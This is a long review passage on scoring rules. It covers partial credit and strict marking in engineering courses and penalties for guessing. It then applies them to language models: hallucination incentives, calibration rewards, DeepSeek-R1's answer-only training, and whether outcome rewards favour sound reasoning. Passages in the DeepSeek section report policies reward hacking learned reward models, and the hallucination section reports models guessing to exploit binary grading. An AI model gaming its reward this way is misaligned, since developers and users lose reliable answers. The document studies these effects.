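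Most of the gap in the dynamics result arises at the first step of a single problem, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. Students had to draw a diagram of the forces on a rotating body, write the equations of motion, and solve them. In the strict section, 95.5% drew the diagram correctly, against 48.2% in the usual section. Among students with a correct diagram, 72% of the strict section and 56% of the usual section produced a competent solution, but slightly fewer in the strict section reached a fully correct answer (27% against 32%). The strict section's instructor had particularly emphasized these diagrams, and that emphasis, rather than the marking, may explain much of the difference. Students in the usual section also had grades about a third of a standard deviation lower in two related courses.

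The same paper reports that under the usual marking, a student who left one force out of the diagram and did everything else correctly could get 90%, whereas the strict rule counted the solution as not competent. Whether that student deserves 90% is debatable, because a missing force can indicate confusion about the whole problem or just an oversight that the student would have caught with five more minutes.

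In Craugh's comparison, the markers used ordinary partial credit for everyone, so the final didn't favour students trained under one rule. The strict sections showed no general advantage. Because the marks included partial credit, they can't show whether students in the strict sections finished more of the problems.

### Effects on weaker students

Craugh found signs that students who entered the course with weaker records did better on the final in the strict sections than similar students did in the usual ones. The advantage disappeared at a previous grade average of about 3.6 out of 4. This finding comes from two fitted lines, one based on only 47 students, without a test of whether their slopes differ. The strict sections also required students to discuss their difficulties with the instructor before a third attempt at a problem, so those who struggled most got extra teaching.

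Evidence from the SMART courses is less encouraging. *The Differing Impact of a New Assessment Framework on Student Success*, which covers 1,275 students at Michigan State, reports that students with A and B grades were relatively unaffected. Those in the low C range either changed how they studied and succeeded, or scored well below 50% and had to repeat the course. It found no significant difference in SMART grades by parents' education or by eligibility for a federal grant for students from poorer families. *Effects of a New Assessment Model on Female and Under-Represented Minority Students*, by Recktenwald, Grimm and colleagues, found no significant gap between men and women or between minority students and others. It did find lower grades among women from under-represented minorities, who averaged 1.86 out of 4 in the SMART sections, but there were only 14 of them, and they had entered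 with lower grades.

Interviews suggest why the same rule might help some students more than others. Elby gives preliminary results in *Collaborative Research* from a trial of SMART at the University of Maryland. Students who were keeping up with their work tended to become less anxious and to prepare for exams by trying to understand what they were doing. Students who had several jobs or were struggling in other courses had no time to spare for appeals and retakes, and they changed their study habits little or not at all.

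Students at Cornell also responded unevenly. Five reported that they now worked practice problems through to a fully correct solution, where before they might have stopped just short. Others prepared for the conceptual questions first and left the rest for later, because they could retake the harder parts of a midterm but not the conceptual questions. Without graded homework, the strict section also reported spending less time on homework, 2.6 hours a week against 4.3, and only partly made up for this with other study.

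Students react even to small differences in how attempts count. *Comparison of Grade Replacement and Weighted Averages for Second-Chance Exams* (Herman, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared two rules for optional retakes in a computing course at Illinois. Under the first, the retake score replaced the original but was capped at 90%. Under the second, the final mark was 90% of the better score plus 10% of the worse one. For a student who first scored 85, a perfect retake added 5 points under the first rule and 13.5 under the second. Marginally competent students were significantly more likely to take the retake under the second rule, and students also appear to have learned more. The instructor stayed the same, but the period in which students could sit each exam was extended at about the same time as the rule changed.

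### Marks for the answer alone

A later experiment at Michigan State came close to marking only the final answer, which none of these courses did. In *Paper or Silicon*, Ardister, Recktenwald and Roccabianca (2024) let about a tenth of a class take the simpler parts of their exams on a computer. The program checked each answer and immediately told the student whether it was right. A right answer earned 100% on the first attempt and 80% on any of the next three or four. The students also worked on paper, so the researchers could compare the computer's marks with those a human reader would have given under the strict rule.

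They report one problem in detail, on the stress in a loaded beam. The computer gave credit to nine of the sixteen students, but the human reader credited only five of those nine. Of the four false positives, one student had made two mistakes that cancelled out, and another had left forces out of the diagram that happened not to affect this answer. The other two had learned from the computer that their answers were wrong and guessed that changing a sign would fix them. Another student earned 80% under both methods after changing a sign without knowing why.

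In a survey, eight of the students said they always looked for their mistake before trying again, but also that they often tried the opposite sign. We can't tell how common this is from sixteen volunteers and one problem. But the incentive to guess is clear enough, because an answer on a problem of this kind has only two possible signs, and a second attempt loses the student 20% of the marks however they arrive at it.

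### Criteria that students see in advance

Many teachers who keep partial credit try to improve it by giving students the rubric before they start work. *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed the research and concluded that rubrics can make marking more consistent, especially when markers judge each criterion separately, the criteria are specific to the topic, and markers have training or sample answers. It was more cautious about whether rubrics help students learn, but saw potential, mainly because they make the teacher's expectations explicit. *The Use of Scoring Rubrics for Formative Assessment Purposes Revisited* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2013) concluded that rubrics may improve students' work, but that the effect depends on how teachers use them.

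Both conclusions draw on measured effects of different kinds. Agreement between markers is relatively easy to measure, but it doesn't show that the criteria capture what matters. A gain in students' marks is ambiguous if the markers use the same rubric the students could see, because the students may have improved only on the points it lists.

Mabry (1999) argued in *Writing to the Rubric* that rubrics standardise the teaching of writing as well as its scoring, and that an essay can meet every criterion and still have little substance. In *Assessment as Learning?*, Torrance (2007) drew on research in English colleges and workplace training to argue that explicit criteria, combined with coaching, can lead to "criteria compliance" in place of learning. Sadler (2009), who was concerned more with markers than students, argued in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and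 Grading* that a fixed list cannot represent how an experienced judge weighs a complex piece of work, so the total score may not match the quality of the whole. Torrance's argument is supported by observation of real courses, but none of the three establishes how much learning students lose.

The Michigan State rule is also a rubric that students know in advance, but it gives no points for separate criteria, so a correct equation earns nothing unless the rest of the solution works. The rule therefore rewards complete solutions by design, while the "correct approach" marking it replaced could reward fragments. The evidence that students respond by producing more complete solutions is much weaker. It comes mainly from the team that designed the courses, and the Cornell trial, the only one to mark the same final both ways, found little sign that they do. Also, no study here changed only the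 marking rule.

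## Guessing and penalties for wrong answers

The Michigan State students who flipped a sign and resubmitted had little to lose by guessing, and they would have had nothing to lose if a right answer earned 1 mark and a wrong answer or a blank earned 0. Under that rule, a student who is only 5% sure of an answer still gains 0.05 of a mark on average by writing it down.

### The correction for guessing

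Examiners can remove this advantage by charging for errors. For a multiple-choice question with $k$ options, the classical correction gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and $-1/(k-1)$ for a wrong answer. A student who picks blindly is right with probability $1/k$ and scores on average

$$\frac{1}{k}-\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1}=0$$

With four options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a mark, which cancels the average gain only from blind guessing. A student who can rule out one option and picks at random from the other three earns 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3, or 1/9 of a mark on average, and ruling out two raises this to 1/3.

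A larger penalty makes guessing unprofitable for better-informed students too. If an error costs $L$ and the student has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p-(1-p)L$ on average. This beats a blank when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. An examiner who wants answers only from students whose confidence exceeds some threshold $t$ should therefore set

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. A student who answers when 60% sure scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 marks on average, while one who is 90% sure gains 0.6. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 need penalties of 1 and 9. The classical correction is the case $t=1/k$, where the threshold equals the confidence of someone guessing blindly among $k$ options.

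The examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ for a blank and 0 for an error, so penalising wrong answers is equivalent to giving partial credit for "I don't know". When $t$ is 0.75, a student who is 60% sure would average 0.6 by answering but get 0.75 by leaving the question blank.

### Students who leave blanks

Exams that have penalised wrong answers include India's JEE, an engineering entrance test, and earlier versions of the American SAT, according to the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Massengill and Shuford (1966) derived test-taking strategies for six scoring procedures in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*. Such strategies usually suit a student who wants the highest expected score and can judge how likely each answer is to be right.

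Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, critically examine both assumptions. They note that examiners typically combine the classical correction with instructions that discourage guessing, and that students who obey those instructions too faithfully lose marks. Suppose two students have each narrowed 20 four-option questions down to two options. The one who picks at random between them gains 6.7 marks on average, while the one who leaves the questions blank gets nothing. They know the same amount, so the difference in their scores comes only from their willingness to take a risk.

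*Shut Up And Guess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case that fits this pattern. A student declined on principle to guess on a true-or-false test that deducted half a mark for each error. Guessing on thirty such questions would have gained 7.5 marks on average, with only about a 2% chance of a net loss. The student guessed freely on a later test that had no penalty. The post attributes the difference to fear of losing points.

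The wording of a scoring rule, as well as its arithmetic, may affect whether people guess. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments in which participants read about hypothetical tests and stated how certain they would need to be before answering. Someone who only wanted the highest expected score would require the same certainty whether wrong answers lost 3 marks or blanks earned 75% credit. But prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, predicts that people treat losses and gains differently, so they might behave differently under the two rules.

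Budescu and Bar-Hillel favored simply counting right answers, because that rule discourages blanks and is robust when test takers have different motives or misjudge their own uncertainty. Their argument is about decisions and doesn't establish how many marks cautious students lose in practice. It is persuasive for ranking students, even though the rule leaves the examiner with the guessing floor of item response theory. The rule also makes guessing the best policy for everyone, which is awkward if the examination is meant to teach as well as measure. Examiners can instead ask students to report their uncertainty directly. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes examinations in which students assign a probability to every option, and a special scoring rule makes guessing a poor strategy.

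### Language models that guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the published successor to the 2025 preprint, that language models guess for the same reason students do. They trace hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) to two sources. The first is the initial training on text, which gives a model no pattern for working out an isolated fact such as an obscure person's birthday. The second is binary grading. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give it less credit than a fair answer containing factual errors.

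Their figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, illustrate the incentive.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

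When the instructions don't state how answers are scored, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting one point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2 for o4-mini. When the instructions say that errors carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini answers almost every question and is also more accurate than o4-mini. Its accuracy rises by only 5.8 points even though it answers about 62% more of the questions, so most of the extra answers are wrong.

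Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question itself. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. All four abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 every model still scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

The experiment also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With unstated scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. With the penalty stated, it improved every model's score. This supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting such remedies. The experiment did not train any model under different marking rules, so the link between benchmarks and what models learn is a reasonable inference but remains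 untested here.

### Penalties during training

In GRPO, the size of the penalty for a wrong answer makes no difference if every rollout in the group gives an answer, because scores of 1 and −3 then produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0.

The penalty does matter when a rollout abstains. Suppose two rollouts are right, one is wrong and one says "I don't know". Under answer matching, the abstention and the error both have an advantage of −1. With a penalty of 3, the scores are 1, 1, −3 and 0. The advantages are then +0.76 for each right answer, −1.68 for the error and +0.15 for the abstention. In general, abstention becomes more likely when the share of right answers among the rollouts that answer is below the threshold. Here the share is two thirds and the threshold is three quarters. But a policy that never abstains can't learn to do so from the penalty alone. Developers would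 first have to elicit some abstentions, perhaps through the prompt.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Writing $a$ for correctness, 1 or 0, their reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to assess forecasts since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

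$$E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The first term grows with $p$, and the second is zero when the stated confidence equals $p$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.6, but 0.20 if it states a confidence of 1.

This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. If a system answers whenever $q$ exceeds $t$ and otherwise receives $t$ for abstaining, its score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is $(R+1)/2$. The calibration reward therefore trains a model for every threshold at once and lets the user decide how much confidence is enough. It still rewards guessing, since even an unlikely answer earns $p^2$ on average if the stated confidence is accurate.

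Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would again reward deliberately wrong answers over some honest attempts. An answer with an even chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0.

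Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs from the passages. They also trained it separately on mathematics. The table gives accuracy, then calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Test | Before training | Answer matching | Calibration reward |
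|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Five other datasets, after mathematics training | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly with little loss of accuracy, but a calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict whether the answer-matched model was right was equally well calibrated and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it required a second large model.

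Training with the calibration reward improved calibration more than written reflection did. When the researchers prompted the answer-matched model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

### Confidence without better reasoning

Work in 2026 has tied the calibration reward more closely to the reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the formula of correctness minus Brier score, but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies selective prediction, in which a system answers when it is confident enough and otherwise defers. It applies the Brier score to the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options after reasoning, rather than to stated confidence, and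 does not reward the reasoning itself.

They compared this method with GRPO on four small models, of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. GRPO-trained models gave at least 99% confidence to more than 60% of their wrong answers, compared with about 1% or less for models trained with the Brier score. A user who accepted the most confident answers first and stopped when the error rate reached 20% could accept answers to 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions with the new method. Accuracy also rose by 2.6 to 4.1 points.

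The results were less favorable when the models checked proposed answers to school mathematics problems. The smallest model became better at ranking its answers by reliability, but its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Gao and colleagues extended the comparison from three training runs to five and still found a loss of 2.0 points.

Unlike the first stage, a second stage rewarded the reasoning, based on the Brier score of the answer probabilities that followed it. This produced no detectable improvement over the first stage, and the Brier score worked no better as a reward for reasoning than simple correctness. The experiment can't rule out a benefit, because the models were small, training was short and reasoning was mostly capped at 256 or 320 tokens.

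None of these rewards depends on whether the steps are valid. Under a penalty of 3, solutions A and C to the divisibility problem would each score 1, while B and D would each score −3. B's sound argument with one wrong digit would score below a blank answer, and C would still get full marks despite its unsupported leap. A penalty does make checking more valuable, since raising the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90% adds 0.4 of a mark instead of 0.1. But a model can also raise that chance by recalling a memorised answer, and if that answer is usually right, high confidence in it is well calibrated.

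## DeepSeek-R1: training on the final answer alone

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason using a reward that did not depend on its reasoning steps. DeepSeek started with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The company's account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), argues that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking a model needs, and that copying them might keep a model from finding better methods. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

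### The reward and the reasons for it

The reward was an accuracy score plus a format score, with equal weight. In mathematics, the accuracy score came from answer matching. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Programs had to pass a set of tests. Science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of earning full marks.

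The model earned the format score by putting its reasoning between two tags and its answer after them, regardless of what the reasoning said. Once every rollout in a group has the tags, they all get the same format score, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward, which leaves only answer matching.

DeepSeek decided against learned reward models because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have required more computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps but gave that up for similar reasons. *DeepSeek-R1* documents one case of reward hacking, from a later stage of the project. A reward model for helpfulness gave the policy steadily higher scores while the policy's results on competitive programming problems got worse. That is a good reason for caution, but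 that reward model had learned people's preferences about general requests, so the case doesn't show how a grader with specific criteria for a mathematical solution would have fared.

### What the model learned

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had filtered test questions out of its training data but concedes that paraphrases of older ones could have remained. The model also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which memorisation can't easily explain because the contest took place after the base model's training data ends.

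The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its work. Three experts listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. Since the responses also got longer, checking may not have taken up a larger share of the text.

The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Nobody rewarded the word, and *DeepSeek-R1* presents its rise as an "aha moment" that nobody had programmed. At step 8,200, however, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the extra room may partly explain the timing. The base model had also been trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and may have picked up some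 of the style there. To test whether the method works without such exposure, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model released before OpenAI's o1. That model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Answer matching can therefore improve reasoning in a model that was never trained on a reasoning model's output, though this one remained far behind R1-Zero.

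R1-Zero also developed habits that this reward did not penalize. It mixed English and Chinese in a single line of reasoning, and its text was hard to read. After the reasoning, it gave only the final answer, although a user would expect a written solution.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek abandoned the pure form of the method almost immediately and trained DeepSeek-R1, the model it released for general use, in four stages. It first trained the base model on thousands of readable solutions. It then applied reinforcement learning with the same rule-based reward, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Next it sampled solutions, kept the ones it judged correct, and trained on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. The last stage combined answer matching with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

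DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains the order of the stages similarly, saying that rule-based rewards build up fragile reasoning skills and that preference rewards become feasible only when those skills are secure.

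The extra stages did little for mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, two points above R1-Zero, but scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad, at 78.8%. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how well a model responds to general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Researchers have since added the rubric and calibration rewards described earlier, so R1-Zero is best seen as a starting point, though it remains the clearest large-scale example of what a model learns when only its final answer is graded.

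### Why right answers favor sound reasoning

How can a grader that never reads the reasoning improve it? Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer a short proof. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's rollouts on some problem are sound. Sound rollouts reach the right answer at rate $\alpha$, and unsound ones at a lower rate $\beta$. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward in a large group is

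$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

and the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A sound rollout earns $\alpha$ on average. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives its expected advantage,

$$\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

and the same steps give $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$ for an unsound one. Whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises $p$.

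The table shows two cases. Sound rollouts make up 30% of the total in both, and 90% of them reach the right answer.

| | Unsound work right 20% of the time | Unsound work right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Average advantage, sound | +1.00 | +0.19 |
| Average advantage, unsound | −0.43 | −0.08 |
| Any right answer | +1.20 | +0.45 |
| Any wrong answer | −0.83 | −2.21 |

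In the first case, the pressure toward sound reasoning is strong, but only on average. A right answer reached by luck gets +1.20, the same as one reached by sound reasoning, while a sound solution with a slip in the last line gets −0.83. The policy still improves because lucky answers are rare. In the second case they are common, and the pressure toward sound reasoning falls by about four-fifths.

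The average also hides differences among unsound strategies. A strategy with success rate $s$ has an expected advantage of $(s-\mu)/\sigma$, so training reinforces it whenever it succeeds more often than the group as a whole. In the first case, for example, a tenth of all rollouts might recall a memorised answer that is right 80% of the time, while the other unsound rollouts are right only 10% of the time. Unsound work would still be right 20% of the time overall, with an average advantage of −0.43, but recall would average +0.79 and the other unsound rollouts −0.63.

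If training then eliminates the hopeless attempts and leaves sound reasoning and recall in their original ratio of three to one, the remaining unsound work is all recall, which is right 80% of the time. The expected advantage of sound reasoning drops to +0.08. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall as training proceeds, but here it rises from 0.2 to 0.8 because the hopeless attempts disappear first, leaving only the most accurate shortcut. Sound reasoning would still replace recall eventually, but recall would replace sound reasoning if it were right 95% of the time.

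Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce biases that happen to lead to right answers. Their proof also leaves out GRPO's limits on the size of an update and assumes a large group, whereas DeepSeek used 16 rollouts per question. The algebra applies to any property that goes with right answers, not only to sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew. Answer matching therefore promotes sound reasoning, length, or a familiar template to the extent that each predicts right answers on the training problems.

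### New ability or better aim

A policy could get more answers right by learning to solve new problems, or by more reliably solving problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Large values of $k$ reveal abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. For example, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

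They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a model they trained themselves, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

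Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly changes how often the model produces solutions the base model already had, and makes it lose some of them. As further evidence, a base model assigned its trained counterpart's solutions about the same probability as the ones it tended to write itself, though they tested this on only two problems. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

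Some of the base model's correct answers could be luck. Someone who answered AIME problems with random numbers from 0 to 999 would get about 64% of them right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models vary their answers more than trained ones, so they are more likely to hit the right one by chance. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions. On a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six questions and the trained model for four. They saw the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

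Wen and colleagues made the check systematic. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled solutions meet this standard, the chance that a random selection of $K$ includes at least one is

$$1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times, and the researchers reported results for three standards: at least one favorable verdict, a majority, or all. They tested a trained 32-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues had also examined, along with its base model. The base model again caught up when only answers were graded. The trained model kept a clear lead under the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 contest is the better evidence because it took place after the base model's training data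 ends. Two easier problem sets showed little difference, and a set with many physics problems showed no improvement.

The comparison depends on a fairly small judge, which the researchers checked by hand only on some difficult problems. They also required reasoning to be complete and accurate, so the base model may have lost credit for valid but terse solutions. That could explain part of the conflict with Yue and colleagues' hand checks, which covered only a few problems.

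The two positions are closer than they seem. GRPO can reinforce a solution only if the policy generates it, which supports the reweighting view. But a habit reinforced on easy problems can make sound solutions to hard ones far more likely. If the base model would generate such a solution once in a million attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts will almost never find it. Whether training created a new ability or made existing solutions more likely is then partly a matter of definition. Either way, the AIME results suggest that answer matching made sound solutions more common, not just correct answers.

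Wen and colleagues repeated the training run and found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise in the first steps and kept rising. By step 180, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Answer matching can no longer correct flawed reasoning on a question once every rollout in the group has the right answer.

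### Gains from random rewards

All of this assumes that the policy improves because of the information in the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which consists of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with random ones.

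Random rewards don't depend on the text, so every kind of solution has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. Clipping could favor common habits because it limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. With a limit of 20%, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.05 disappears once it reaches 0.06. A token with probability 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts its increase.

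This model already had a useful habit of writing code to reason, without running it. It did so in 65% of its solutions before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, often gained nothing from such rewards.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is and does little to steer it toward better answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. There is evidence that the model had stored some answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The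 gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. According to the review, the question remains open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Memorised problems can't be the full explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly trained OLMo model with rewards decided by coin toss. Each prompt told the model to solve the math problem and show its reasoning, but had random tokens in place of a problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different outcome. The instruction seems to have drawn out behavior the model already had, which some of the random updates happened to reinforce.

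This is a serious problem for comparing graders. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, only 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain depended on whether the reward was correct. If a researcher trains the same model with a rubric and reports a gain of 22 points, the rubric may have contributed almost nothing. Similar gains from an answer matcher and a rubric don't show that the two are equally good, because any reward at all might have produced most of both gains. A fair comparison needs a control run with random rewards, models from more than one family, and test problems newer than the models.

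It also needs a strong baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined several reported gains from reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples, which require no training. Otherwise the training may only have taught the model to format its answers.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Even sound reasoning may have little to do with how a model reached its answer. In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford published two measures of this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

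Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on the text it writes first. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. They then compare this with the probability after the full reasoning:

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Causal importance is near zero if the model already assigned its answer a high probability before writing anything. The measure also penalizes checking, so a model that works out its answer halfway through and spends the other half verifying it will score lower than one that stops when it has the answer.

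Sufficiency measures whether somebody else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with missing steps or even a wrong answer.

The divisibility problem shows why both measures are useful. Solution A includes the calculation 333 + 200 − 66, so a reader who never saw the question can still find 467. Its sufficiency is 1, even if the model knew the answer from the start and the solution's causal importance is zero. Solution C contains only the claim that a little under half of the numbers should qualify. A verifier could work out 467 from the question but not from C alone, so C's sufficiency would be 0.

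Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles, rewarding only the answer. They chose tasks that the untrained model sometimes got right. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference to the answer. On a matrix transformation task, for example, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that skipped the intermediate matrices.

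A further experiment suggests why. The researchers retrained the model on the same tasks to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this model did about as well as the one that reasoned, and was 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. So where the model could learn to answer directly, right answers no longer depended on good reasoning, and rewarding them did not favor good reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' terms, $\beta$ was close to $\alpha$.

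Causal importance and sufficiency increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Across all the tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57) but not clearly with gains in causal importance (0.17, which could easily be chance). R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose by 62 points, and few models could answer such problems without working through them, so the Stanford results don't imply that its reasoning didn't contribute to its answers. Those results come from puzzles and from models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they are most relevant to tasks that are easy enough to answer without working through them.

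The team tested two remedies. It tried the first on eight tasks where both measures had fallen close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the model on a few solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini that contained the reasoning but not the final answer.

| Solutions studied first | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
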